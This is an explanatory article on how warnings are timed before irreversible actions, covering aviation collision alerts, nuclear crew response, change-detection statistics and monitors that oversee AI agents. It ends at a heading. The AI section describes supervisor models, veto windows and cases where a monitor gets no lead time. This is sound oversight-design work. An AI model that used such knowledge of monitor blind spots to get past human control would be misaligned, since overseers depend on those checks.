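# The Timing of Warnings Before Irreversible Actions in Human-Machine and Multi-Agent Systems

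## The time a warning needs and the time it has

A warning system monitors a process that can go wrong and alerts someone who can change its course. Examples include smoke detectors, cockpit alarms that warn of rising ground, controllers who follow aircraft on radar and, more recently, programs that monitor other programs. A correct alert is useless if the person who receives it has no time left to act, but people tend to judge warning systems by their accuracy, meaning how often they miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

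Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*, describe an alerting system as automation that monitors a larger system and sends its human operators messages in time to prevent a rare catastrophe. They use the word "hazard" only for system states that amount to the catastrophe itself. Operators can end up in such a state because the alert never came, came late, or was needless and they responded to it. Winder and Kuchar call an alert a false alarm if it was not needed to prevent the harm. This is hard to establish because once a pilot has turned away, nobody can observe what would have happened on the old course.

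### The inequality

Five links lie between the first sign of danger and a successful correction. A monitor, meaning a person or program that watches a system and can raise an alert or stop an action, has to recognise the danger (detection). The alert has to reach whoever can act on it (delivery). That person has to become aware of it (noticing), work out what it means and choose what to do (deciding), and carry the choice out until the dangerous process has actually halted or changed course (stopping). All five have to fit into the time before the point of no return, which is the last moment at which a correction can still prevent the irreversible outcome:

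detection + delivery + noticing + deciding + stopping < time from the first sign to the point of no return

Lead time is the time between the alert and the point of no return. Response time runs from the alert to the moment the correction takes effect, so it includes every link except detection. The margin is lead time minus response time. If the margin is negative, the correction comes too late, and an alert that was correct is classed as a late alert.

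When two aircraft are descending through cloud towards parallel runways and one swerves towards the other, a controller on the ground has to see the deviation, react, and radio the endangered aircraft, whose pilot then has to start an evasive manoeuvre. Winder and Kuchar note that if the runways are close together and the swerve is sudden, the aircraft can collide before these steps are complete. In simulation studies of one radar-based monitoring system, the chance of a safe escape was too low when the runways were less than 3,400 feet apart. Engineers who wanted closer runways therefore proposed sending the alert straight to the cockpit, which removes the delay from the controller's reaction and the radio call.

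Nuclear engineers make the same comparison under other names. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, compares the time a crew needs for a task with the time available, and treats an action completed after the deadline as no longer beneficial. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in the 2022 manual for its method, divides the crew's work into detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and coordination between teams. (Detection here means noticing a cue, so it corresponds to noticing in the inequality.) *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has nearly the same sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but adds that the steps can overlap. For example, an automatic limit can take effect before anyone understands the problem. When steps overlap, adding up their times overstates the time needed.

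### A worked example

In a fictional case, a maintenance program starts a routine that will wipe a disk that still holds live records. The wipe commits 15 seconds after the first sign of trouble. A monitor alerts an operator, who can cancel the wipe.

| Link | Duration | Clock at the end of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 s | 4 s |
| Delivery | 1 s | 5 s |
| Noticing | 5 s | 10 s |
| Deciding | 6 s | 16 s |
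| Stopping | 2 s | 18 s |

The alert fired at 4 seconds, giving a lead time of 11 seconds before the disk was lost. The response needed 14 seconds, so the margin was minus 3 seconds. Every link in the warning chain worked, but the operator was still deciding when the records were lost.

An earlier alert, a faster response or a delayed action could each have saved them. If the monitor recognised the danger after half a second instead of four, the margin would be plus half a second, but earlier alerts usually rest on less evidence and so bring more false alarms. A siren that cut noticing from 5 seconds to 1 would shorten the response to 10 seconds and leave one to spare, if people really respond that fast, which only measurement can show. A ten-second hold on the action would move the point of no return from 15 to 25 seconds and the margin from minus 3 to plus 7, even with the same slow monitor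 and operator. Such a hold is called a veto window, a fixed delay during which someone can cancel an announced action, which otherwise goes ahead when the delay ends. It also delays every harmless wipe by ten seconds, and it doesn't help if no alert fires.

### Why an average margin misleads

Suppose the designer adopts enough of these remedies to bring the average margin up to plus 3 seconds. Operators still differ, and so do the moments at which alerts find them. If the margin follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, then zero lies exactly one standard deviation below the mean, and

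P(margin < 0) = Φ((0 − 3) / 3) = Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. About 16% of corrections, nearly one in six, still come late. To get that down to 1% at the same spread, the designer needs a mean margin of about 7 seconds. Consistency counts as much as speed here: halving the standard deviation does the same for the late share as doubling the mean, and either brings it to about 2%. The spread also has two sources. If lead time and response time vary independently, their variances add, so standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.4 seconds are enough to produce the 3 seconds assumed above.

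Real response times have a longer tail of slow responses than a bell curve. Chang reports that a lognormal distribution, which has such a tail, generally fits the recorded times of nuclear operators better than the alternatives. The 95th percentile, the time that only 5% of responses exceed, could reach six times the median, though for long tasks a ratio of two looked like a reasonable bound. If the fictional operator's median response is 14 seconds, the slowest 5% of responses take more than 28 seconds at a ratio of two and more than 84 seconds at a ratio of six. The long tail is more relevant to a cancel button than these exact ratios. The ratios should not be applied to one unadjusted, because control-room tasks often take minutes and the data include crews who went wrong at first and then recovered.

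Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, accordingly warn that a single figure for the time required can hide the risk that comes from differences among crews and plant conditions. The remedy in the NRC's method is to work with the full distributions of time required and time available, and to calculate how often the former exceeds the latter. Call that probability P<sub>t</sub>, and let P<sub>c</sub> be the probability that the crew gets the task wrong even with adequate time. The NRC combines them as

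P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

If operators act too late in 16% of cases and wrongly in, say, 10% of the rest, they fail in about 24% of cases overall. The weakest input to this estimate is the time available. Chang finds little information on how it varies and proposes using fixed values until better guidance exists, even though the operators' own actions can change the deadline.

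### Who sets the clock

In the aircraft case, the hazard is external, such as a mountain or another aircraft. The crew cannot pause the approach, so distance and closing speed determine how long they have to respond, and waiting is dangerous. They have to act to avoid a collision, for example by climbing or turning.

In the disk example, the hazard is the system's own action, and nobody loses anything if the program does nothing. A missile launch is similar because the missile harms nobody until someone fires it. In both cases, the correction is not to act, and the actor can often choose to wait, which is why delay was among the remedies. But a ship's crew who believe that an approaching aircraft is about to attack them must consider both when the aircraft might strike and when their own fire would become irreversible. Holding fire protects the aircraft if they are wrong and exposes the ship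 if they are right, and deciding whether to hold fire also takes time.

### The point of no return and the moment of harm

The point of no return can come well before the harm. If a missile cannot be recalled, that point is the launch, minutes before the deaths. An aircraft heading for a ridge reaches that point some seconds before impact, when no manoeuvre it can fly will clear the ridge. Someone who deletes records without a backup reaches it at once, though people may not miss the records for weeks. An alert that comes between the point of no return and the harm may give people a chance to take cover, but it cannot prevent the outcome, so lead time has to be measured to the point of no return rather than to the harm.

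Some harm also happens in stages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that once people have acted on harmful outputs, or the effects have spread into other systems, stopping the source may prevent further damage without undoing the earlier consequences. Such a process has several points of no return, and stopping it late prevents only the harm that lies beyond the last one it passed.

The point of no return depends on what anyone can undo. Moving a file to a recycle bin is reversible because the user can easily restore it. Deleting a database is repairable, but with some loss, if the company can restore all but the last day's entries from a nightly backup. Sending a confidential message is irreversible once a stranger has read it. These labels depend on the surroundings as well as the action. The same delete command is reversible with a recycle bin, repairable with only a nightly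 backup, and irreversible with neither. Reversibility can also expire. If the bin empties itself after thirty days, the point of no return is day thirty, and a warning on day twenty-nine still comes in time.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling software tools. The model writes a request, called a tool call, to do something such as send an email or change a database. Ordinary software executes the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. A pipeline is a group of agents that pass work and messages to one another. The harm step is the step that causes the damage when it is executed, and a gate is a check that an action must pass before it is executed.

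*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to production databases and the deployment of code to live systems as examples of irreversible actions. It argues that reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough when their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk. Some of them seem repairable with effort, but a team can restore its database only if it has a good backup. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, but acknowledges that some actions may be irreversible. Operators can have control over those actions only if there is a pause before execution.

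For agents, warning time is often better measured in steps than in seconds, because a monitor can intervene between steps. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a supervising model watches an agent in a simulated back office. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor sees the proposed action and can let it proceed or, once per run, replace it with another. *SafetyDrift* (2026) estimated from 285 recorded runs how agents move between levels of risk. An agent at the "mild" level had a 13% probability of moving directly to "violated" on the next step, a state with no exit in the model. In those cases, a monitor that alerts only when risk rises above mild has no lead time.

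### Finding the deadline

So far someone has always known where the deadline lay. For a missile launch that is fair enough. It is much less obvious for a cook with an assistant talking in their ear, and Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, had to define it. They took 115 recorded sessions in which a remote human instructor sees a task through the user's camera and speaks up when needed. For each unprompted intervention, annotators marked the first specific sign that help might be needed, the moment at which the evidence became unambiguous, and the latest useful time:

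latest useful time = min(task expiry, dialogue cutoff)

The task expires once the advice no longer fits the situation as worded. By then the user may have finished the step in question, begun to fix the error alone, or moved on so far that the instructor would need to phrase the advice differently. The dialogue cutoff is the first reply or action that presupposes the advice. An intervention that begins exactly at the latest useful time is too late.

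In one session, a user picks up a fork when the task calls for a knife. The first sign of the mistake appears 81.20 seconds into the recording, and the fork is identifiable at 82.84. The instructor begins the correction about half a second later, at 83.35. The latest useful time for a warning is 85.38, when the user starts to reach for the knife. The instructor therefore has 2.54 seconds between clear evidence and the deadline. The instructor finishes speaking at 87.85, about 2.5 seconds after the deadline.

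This deadline is precise, but it is not a point of no return. Holding a fork does no irreversible damage, and the window closed when it did partly because the advice was working. The definition also times the start of speech, so anyone using it to calculate a margin would still have to subtract the time the listener takes to notice, decide and stop. The deadline is hard to locate, too. On one of the two datasets, a model proposed the latest useful times and human reviewers moved 56% of them, by a median of 0.95 seconds, which is a large change in a window of two or three seconds.

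Current AI assistants rarely intervene within such windows. On a scale from 0 to 1 that credits correct advice at a good moment, human instructors scored above 0.88 for unprompted interventions, while every AI system in the main comparison scored below 0.07. When Zhao and colleagues told Google's Gemini when to speak, its score on one dataset rose from 0.063 to 0.259, so much of the difficulty was in deciding whether and when to intervene. A simplified version of their own assistant spoke up unprompted about fifteen times a minute. Its timing score on that dataset rose from 0.046 to 0.119, but only 2% of those interruptions were correct and well timed.

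## When an alert should fire

An earlier alert would have saved the records in the disk example, but early alerts bring more false alarms. Designers manage this tradeoff by setting a threshold, the amount of evidence required before the alert fires. A wipe that will destroy live records may look just like a harmless one in its first second, and by the time the difference is obvious a few seconds later, the operator can no longer prevent the loss.

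Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions, 10 of them hazardous, and its designer has to pick one of two thresholds. The numbers are invented.

| | Early threshold | Late threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions detected | 9 | 10 |
| Losses prevented | 9 | 4 |
| False alarms | 400 | 20 |

The late threshold is much more accurate than the early one. It detects every hazardous action, and one in three of its alerts is correct, compared with about one in 45 for the early threshold. But six of its ten correct alerts come too late to prevent the losses.

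Moving from the late threshold to the early one prevents five more losses and adds 380 false alarms. If a loss costs L and a false alarm costs F, the early threshold is better when

5L > 380F, or L > 76F

The early threshold is clearly right for a monitor on database deletions, where a false alarm wastes a minute of someone's time and a loss wastes days of work. It may not be right if every false alarm stops an assembly line. If a loss is less than five times as bad as a false alarm, even the late threshold isn't worth using, because it prevents four losses but raises 20 false alarms.

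The break-even point depends on how rare the hazards are. If they were ten times rarer and the monitor were otherwise the same, the early threshold would prevent only 0.5 more losses per 10,000 actions, and L would have to exceed about 760F. The break-even point also depends on how fast people respond. If operators were quick enough to prevent losses in eight of the ten cases that the late threshold detects, the early threshold would prevent only one more loss, and L would have to exceed 380F. A faster response therefore lets the designer wait for better evidence. The calculation assumes that F is the same for every false alarm, but people may be slower to act on the next alert after 400 false ones.

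### Three grounds for an alert

Designers also have to decide what the evidence should show. Winder and Kuchar's 2000 report distinguishes three philosophies of alerting and illustrates them with three systems for the parallel-runway case. It calls an aircraft's swerve towards its neighbour a blunder.

The simplest rule is to alert on any clear deviation from normal. The Precision Runway Monitor, a radar display for controllers, alerts the controller when an aircraft enters, or is about to enter, a forbidden strip of airspace between two approach paths. It doesn't predict collisions, so it alerts even if no aircraft is flying on the other side. The advantages are that a collision cannot happen without a deviation and that controllers can see at once why the alert fired. But the alert doesn't guarantee that the endangered aircraft can still escape. Engineers have to establish that separately,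 and their simulations of this system gave an average over all encounters, which can hide positions from which escape is unlikely.

NASA's Airborne Information for Lateral Spacing, a proposed cockpit system, followed the second philosophy, alerting only on a predicted hazard. It projected a set of tracks that the aircraft might follow if nobody intervened, and alerted the pilots if any led to a near collision within a specified time. This was meant to limit false alarms, but a predicted collision does not show whether the pilots can still avoid it. The predictions also depended on assumptions about how aircraft stray, chiefly that they turn smoothly off course and may then fly straight. The evaluation simulated the same kind of blunder, so Winder and Kuchar caution that the system's good results may not carry over to real blunders.

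Under the third philosophy, the alert fires only when the safety of the evasive manoeuvre becomes marginal. This ties the alert directly to the point of no return, but designers lose direct control over false alarms, because the manoeuvre can become marginal even when the two aircraft would have passed each other safely without it.

### The MIT logic for parallel runways

Kuchar and Brenda Carpenter built a prototype of this third kind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1990s. At short intervals, the program goes through the following steps:

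1. It takes the measured position and motion of two aircraft, the host, whose pilot would receive the alert, and the intruder, which may be blundering.
2. It simulates the host making a climbing turn away from the intruder, as if the alert had just fired.
3. It simulates the intruder on many different paths, weighted by how probable each one is given its present motion.
4. It works out the probability that the two come within 500 feet of each other before a fixed time limit.
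5. If that probability is below 0.001, the alert waits and the calculation starts again with new measurements. If it has reached 0.001, the alert fires.

The threshold of 0.001 applies to the probability of a collision despite the evasive manoeuvre. The probability of a collision if nobody acts may be far higher. The designers considered a failure rate of one in a thousand barely acceptable and expected that waiting longer could raise it. An earlier alert would be safer but more likely to be a false alarm. On a normal approach to runways that are far enough apart, the probability of a collision despite the manoeuvre stays close to zero, so no alert fires.

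Winder and Kuchar find several weaknesses in this logic. The most serious is that real blunders are too rare to provide the data needed to check the weights in step 3, so nobody knows how far the calculated 0.001 may be from the true figure. Step 2 also assumes that the host manoeuvres perfectly, so a pilot who reacts slowly or turns too gently has a worse chance than the calculation suggests. An escape counts as safe if the aircraft stay apart until the time limit, even if they would collide just after it. Controllers, who have to sort out the traffic afterwards, might also want the aircraft to be on diverging courses, but a stricter definition of safety makes the alert fire earlier and so adds false alarms. The designers also tested the logic only with two aircraft, and they already knew which one was the blunderer.

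With three aircraft the problem is much bigger. There are four possibilities (nobody is blundering, or one of the three is) and eight combinations of commands if each aircraft can either turn away or carry on. Winder and Kuchar propose combining two of the philosophies. A clear departure from the normal path would trigger the alert and identify the blunderer, and the escape calculation would determine which of the other aircraft should turn away. A neighbour close to the blunderer would be told to climb and turn, while one further along the approach could continue to land. Engineers would run the simulations beforehand, because they are too slow to run live for several aircraft. They would check that an escape remains from every point at which the alert can fire, and store the results as simple distance limits.

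Winder and Kuchar also estimated how much warning time a system gains by tolerating false alarms. They simulated an aircraft drifting about its path in gusts, then made it blunder in three ways at 145 knots. With a threshold that produced an average of one false alarm per 1,000 seconds of normal flight, the alert fired about 42 seconds before an aircraft in a gentle banked turn had strayed 2,500 feet. When the threshold took account of the aircraft's roll as well as its position and heading, the alert fired up to a second sooner, because an aircraft banks before it moves sideways. But one false alarm per 1,000 seconds means one every three approaches, or slightly more than three. Even the strictest settings they tried, with one false alarm per 5,000 seconds or so, would give a false alarm on one approach in 17, and they note that a usable system may need a much lower rate.

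### Successful alerts against false alarms

Kuchar (1995), in *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems*, developed a way to study this trade, and its central tool is the system operating characteristic curve. At any moment in an encounter, let p<sub>N</sub> be the probability of a collision if no alert ever fires, and p<sub>A</sub> the probability of a collision if the alert fires now. An alert at that moment then has

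P(false alarm) = 1 − p<sub>N</sub>
P(successful alert) = 1 − p<sub>A</sub>

The curve plots the success probability on the vertical axis against the false-alarm probability on the horizontal one. For an invented encounter that will end in a collision unless somebody acts, it might pass through these points:

| Time to collision | p<sub>N</sub> | p<sub>A</sub> | P(false alarm) | P(successful alert) |
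|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 10% | 0.1% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 15 s | 60% | 1% | 40% | 99% |
| 8 s | 95% | 15% | 5% | 85% |
| 3 s | 99% | 80% | 1% | 20% |

The encounter starts near the top right corner, where an alert would almost certainly be both effective and unnecessary. As evidence accumulates, the point moves left. The ideal place for the alert is the top left corner, where a collision is certain without an alert and impossible with one. Real encounters seldom pass through that corner, because by the time the danger is certain, some escape options have gone and the curve has started to fall towards zero on both axes. Along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, p<sub>A</sub> equals p<sub>N</sub>. Below it, an alert is more likely to cause a collision than to prevent one.

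Engineers had long used a similar curve from radar work, the receiver operating characteristic, which plots correct detections against false alarms. It does not distinguish correct alerts that come late from those that come in time. In *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Hansman recommends the older curve for faults inside a machine, such as low oil pressure or an engine fire, where the logic is well defined. He argues that the analysis for traffic, terrain and weather has to include the vehicle's path and the operator's response.

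His slides work through the case of a car approaching an obstacle. If r is the distance to the obstacle, d the braking distance and v the speed, then the alert fires

t = (r − d) / v

seconds before the driver has to brake. A car that travels at 100 feet per second, needs 300 feet to stop and gets its alert 500 feet from the obstacle has t = 2 seconds. Whether that is enough depends on the driver. In the distribution on the slides, the most common response time is 1.07 seconds, with a long tail of slower ones. The slides plot the result for values of t from 0 to 4 seconds. A larger t lets more of the slow drivers stop in time, but it also means more alerts for drivers who would have braked anyway. Variation in how hard drivers brake makes the trade worse again.

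In *Evaluating Alerting and Guidance Performance of a UAS Detect-And-Avoid System*, Lee, Park, Thipphavong and colleagues (2016) examined the trade-off on a much larger scale. Pilots of unmanned aircraft cannot look out of a window, so they need a system that detects other traffic and warns them in time to stay "well clear" of it, meaning outside a set distance. For NASA, Lee and colleagues simulated the airspace of the whole United States. They took other traffic from radar recordings of aircraft flying under visual rules, added unmanned aircraft on expected future missions, and modelled a pilot who responds with a delay. They tried nine settings of two alert thresholds, the predicted time until the aircraft would no longer be well clear and the predicted horizontal distance at which they would pass. They ran each setting twice, predicting the unmanned aircraft's path once from its current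 course and once from its intended route, for a total of 18 simulations.

The distance threshold affected performance more than either the time threshold or the prediction method did. Larger distance thresholds gave longer lead times and fewer missed alerts, but also more false alerts. This is unsurprising, since a larger threshold catches dangerous traffic while its course is still uncertain, along with a lot of traffic that will pass safely. Lead time correlated strongly with the pilot's ability to stay well clear. Lee and colleagues measured lead time up to the predicted loss of well clear, which comes before any collision, so their figures understate the time left before the point of no return. Their result supports longer lead times, but they leave it to the people who set the standards to decide how many false alerts are worth accepting in return.

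### Counting later chances to alert

A designer who compares p<sub>A</sub> with p<sub>N</sub> is comparing an alert now with no alert at all. In most encounters, the system can also wait a moment, gather more information and alert then if necessary. *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) shows how to account for this option. In its example, an aircraft flies towards a mountain with its autopilot in one of two modes. One mode will take it over the summit and the other into the slope, but for the moment the two look the same from outside.

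Some invented numbers show how much the extra option matters. Suppose that the dangerous mode has a probability of 20%, that an alert now would certainly work, and that within a few seconds the flight path will reveal the mode, after which an alert works 98% of the time. A false alarm costs 1 and a crash costs C. The expected costs are then

- alert now: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- never alert: 0.2 × C = 0.2C
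- wait, then alert if necessary: 0.2 × 0.02 × C = 0.004C

If the alert must fire now or never, it should fire whenever C is above 4. If it can wait, it should fire at once only when C is above 200. A real crash is far worse than 200 false alarms, so the pilots should still get the alert immediately. For a lesser hazard, with C between 4 and 200, the now-or-never comparison makes the alert fire too soon. If an alert after the wait worked only half the time, the threshold for firing at once would drop from 200 to 8, leaving little reason to wait.

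In reality the evidence comes in gradually, and the choice between alerting and waiting recurs every fraction of a second. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of such repeated choices under uncertainty. It consists of the possible states of the situation, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state, which is negative for collisions and false alarms. The value U of a state s is

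U(s) = R(s) + γ max<sub>a</sub> E[U(s′)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in that state, γ is a factor that can give later rewards less weight, and the last term is the expected value of the next state s′ under the best available action a. The alert fires when alerting has a higher expected value than waiting. The value of waiting already includes every later opportunity to alert.

Calculating this during a flight would take too long, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. Three states and three steps give 27. Engineers therefore solve the equation beforehand and store the best action for each state in a table, but each additional variable multiplies the table's size. If the monitor cannot observe something important, such as the autopilot's mode, the table also has to cover different degrees of belief about it.

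Winder and Kuchar tested the method on simulated encounters between two aircraft, including one in which the intruder might or might not level off at a safe height. The method matched or outperformed alternative designs on collisions and false alarms. The encounters were simple, with both aircraft in a single vertical plane.

*Hazard alerting based on probabilistic models* (2011 conference paper, 2012 journal article), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, later compared the decision-process method with a fixed threshold on the probability of a collision if nobody acts. The decision process did better when the motion was highly random, because the ability to delay or change an alert matters more then. For some systems and conditions, the fixed threshold performed about as well, and it is much easier to build and explain. But a threshold on the wrong quantity may fail at every setting. *Hazard alerting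 using line-of-sight rate* (2008), also from Lincoln Laboratory, covers a camera-based system that alerts when the direction to another aircraft stops changing, a classic sign of a collision course. In simulation, the system produced frequent false alerts wherever the designers set the threshold, and the paper then formulates the problem as a decision process.

The table works well only if the model of the person who receives the alert is accurate. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, point out that earlier work assumed pilots always respond in the same way. If real pilots respond differently, the logic may delay an alert until a moment that suits only the assumed pilot, which reduces safety. They therefore build uncertainty about the pilot's response into the model.

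Intelligence analysts face the same choice with much worse data. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who can warn a decision maker of an imminent attack or wait for more information. Her choice depends on how likely she thinks each scenario is, how fast the crisis is moving, what she believes the decision maker wants, and how much lead time a proper response needs.

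### False alarms that weaken later alerts

In a decision process like the one for the mountain, a false alarm carries a fixed penalty. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, treats part of that penalty as a weaker response to later alerts. Her model has one part for the signals and another for the human response, which depends on what people remember about the quality of earlier alerts. A longer lead time makes emergency action more effective, but if it also brings more false alerts, fewer people act on the next alert.

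A simplified calculation, which is not Paté-Cornell's own, shows how the two effects can cancel out. Let the benefit of a correct alert be

share of people who respond × share of the loss that they can still prevent

Suppose a town gets ten minutes' warning of a flood, 90% of residents respond, and those who respond can save half of what they would otherwise lose. The alert prevents 45% of the total loss. With twenty minutes' warning they could save 80%, but alerting earlier also causes more false alerts, which make residents less likely to respond. If only 50% respond, the earlier alert prevents 40% of the loss, which is worse even without counting losses from needless evacuations. If 60% respond, it prevents 48%, more than the later alert. The right threshold therefore depends on how quickly false alerts reduce trust, which a designer cannot learn from the sensors.

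Paté-Cornell's method also puts a value on the whole warning system, so an organisation can compare it with other ways of reducing the same risk, such as a higher flood wall. In a later chapter, *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, she stresses that good signals are useful only to an organisation that can filter them, pass them on accurately and react to the true ones.

### Detecting a change before a deadline

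Statisticians have studied a more abstract form of the problem, called quickest change detection. A monitor receives a stream of observations that follow one probability distribution, f<sub>0</sub>, under normal conditions and another, f<sub>1</sub>, after something goes wrong. It has to raise the alarm soon after the change and rarely before it.

E. S. Page, who was interested in factory inspection, published the best-known method in 1954. The monitor keeps a running score S and updates it after each observation x:

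S<sub>n</sub> = max(0, S<sub>n−1</sub> + ln(f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>) / f<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>)))

An observation raises the score if it is more likely after the change than before, and lowers the score if it is less likely. The score can't go below zero, because a long normal period would otherwise leave a deficit that new evidence would have to make up first. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold.

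Albert Shiryaev, in the early 1960s, assumed that the designer knows in advance how likely the change is at each moment. The best rule in that case is to raise the alarm once the probability that the change has already happened passes a threshold. Gary Lorden did without that knowledge in 1971 and judged each rule by its delay in the worst case. He showed that when false alarms are rare Page's method comes close to the best possible, with an average delay of roughly

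delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / information per observation

Information per observation is the average amount each observation adds to the score after the change, ignoring the floor at zero. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. If the observations follow a bell curve and the change shifts its centre by one standard deviation, each observation adds an average of 0.5 nats. The delay is then ln(1,000) / 0.5, or about 14 observations, if one false alarm is allowed per 1,000 observations, and about 23 if one is allowed per 100,000.

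A hundredfold reduction in false alarms thus adds only nine observations to the delay. But if the system commits to an irreversible action 15 observations after the change, those nine make the average alarm come too late. The approximate formula somewhat overestimates the delays here. More exact calculations give about 10 and 20 observations, so the stricter setting still misses the deadline on average.

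With a hard deadline, it makes sense to use the formula in reverse to find the longest achievable average time between false alarms. That time falls exponentially as the response gets slower or the evidence gets weaker. If the alarm has to come within 15 observations, the limit is about e<sup>0.5 × 15</sup>, or 1,800 observations. If the response takes up five of those 15, the limit drops to e<sup>5</sup>, about 150. A better sensor that provided 1 nat per observation would then raise it to e<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000.

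An average delay can mislead in the same way as an average margin. In the bell-curve example, when the threshold gives an average delay of 14 observations, roughly a third of the alarms still come after the fifteenth. For a given rate of false alarms, a designer who cares about the deadline would choose the rule most likely to raise an alarm inside the window, which may not be the rule with the shortest average delay.

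The right alert threshold depends heavily on whether the deadline is known. For a launch at a scheduled time, the threshold can vary with the time left. At the last moment when a response would still work, waiting gains nothing. If a loss is 76 times as bad as a false alarm and the response always works, the alert should fire at that moment if the probability of harm is above 1 in 77, or about 1.3%. If the deadline instead runs from the moment something goes wrong, the time left is unknown, and the threshold has to be low enough at all times.

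## How aircraft warnings are timed

Aircraft instruments can usually measure the distances and speeds that determine how much time is left before an accident. Designers of cockpit warnings can therefore decide in advance how many seconds the crew get to notice an alert, choose a response and carry it out. They have made this decision very differently for warnings about other aircraft, terrain and faults during takeoff. One military system carries out the whole response without the pilot.

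### Collision avoidance: TCAS

Almost every airliner carries the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The United States made it compulsory for large airliners in 1989, three years after a DC-9 and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, and 82 people died. TCAS works without help from the ground. About once a second it sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically with their altitude. The delay in each reply gives the distance, and a series of distances gives the closing speed. The time to closest approach is then roughly

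τ = distance / closing speed

Two aircraft 1.05 nautical miles apart and closing at 200 knots have about 19 seconds before they meet. This time, τ, is the distance divided by the closing speed. It is a poor guide when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a distance of 0.3 nautical miles and a closing speed of 20 knots, τ is still 54 seconds, although a small turn could eliminate most of that time. TCAS therefore also sets a minimum distance, within which the other aircraft fails the horizontal test whatever the value of τ. It applies a similar test to altitude and alerts only if the other aircraft fails both tests.

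The alerts come in two stages. A traffic advisory (TA) is a voice calling "Traffic, traffic" and a changed symbol on the display. It prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, and they may not manoeuvre on it alone. A resolution advisory (RA) is an order to climb, descend or level off, and the pilots have to follow it at once. According to slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the threshold is between 20 and 48 seconds for a TA and between 15 and 35 seconds for an RA. Both lengthen with altitude:

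| Altitude | TA | RA |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,000 ft above the ground | 20 s | none |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above the ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 ft above the ground to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

Near airports, aircraft fly slowly and legitimately close together, so the settings for cruising flight would produce constant false alarms there.

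The RA threshold has to allow time for the pilot's response as well as the manoeuvre. An airline manual quoted in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board on a collision described below, gives the crew 5 seconds to act on a first RA and 2.5 seconds if TCAS then strengthens or reverses it. A first RA usually calls for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the crew take the full 5 seconds and the aircraft needs another 3 to reach that rate, an RA issued 35 seconds before the closest approach will put them about 710 feet from their old path by then. An RA issued 15 seconds before it will put them only about 210 feet away, or about 85 if they take 10 seconds to react. The slower reaction reduces the separation by 125 feet at any altitude, but close to the ground that is more than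 half of it. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a delayed response can negate the protection.

If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate by radio. When one unit selects a climb, it sends the other a message that rules out climbing. If both select the same direction at the same instant, a rule based on their identification codes makes one reverse its choice.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

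On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying passengers and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and his main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict coming and repeatedly tried to phone him but could not get through.

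According to German investigators, the TA sounded in both cockpits 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the controller, who had only just noticed the conflict, ordered the Tupolev to descend. With 36 seconds left, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed the TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend, and they continued after the controller repeated his order. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

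The controller's order would probably have prevented the collision if the 757 had stayed level, and so would the two RAs if both crews had followed them. None of these warnings was therefore a late alert. They failed because they conflicted, since TCAS could not take account of the controller's order and the controller could not see the RAs. The 757's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision, while the controller was busy with another aircraft.

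The investigators also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so each crew could believe it was doing the right thing. The next year, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow an RA even if a controller orders the opposite. This gives priority to the system with the newer information, because a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old and giving the order by voice adds further delay.

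The designers also changed TCAS. It could already reverse an RA during an encounter, but it might not do so if both aircraft were descending within about 100 feet of each other, as they were at Überlingen. According to the FAA, the improvements in version 7.1, the latest version, include better reversals in these "vertical chase" situations. A reversal leaves the crew about half the original reaction time, so it is much less effective than both crews following the first RA.

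### Terrain warnings

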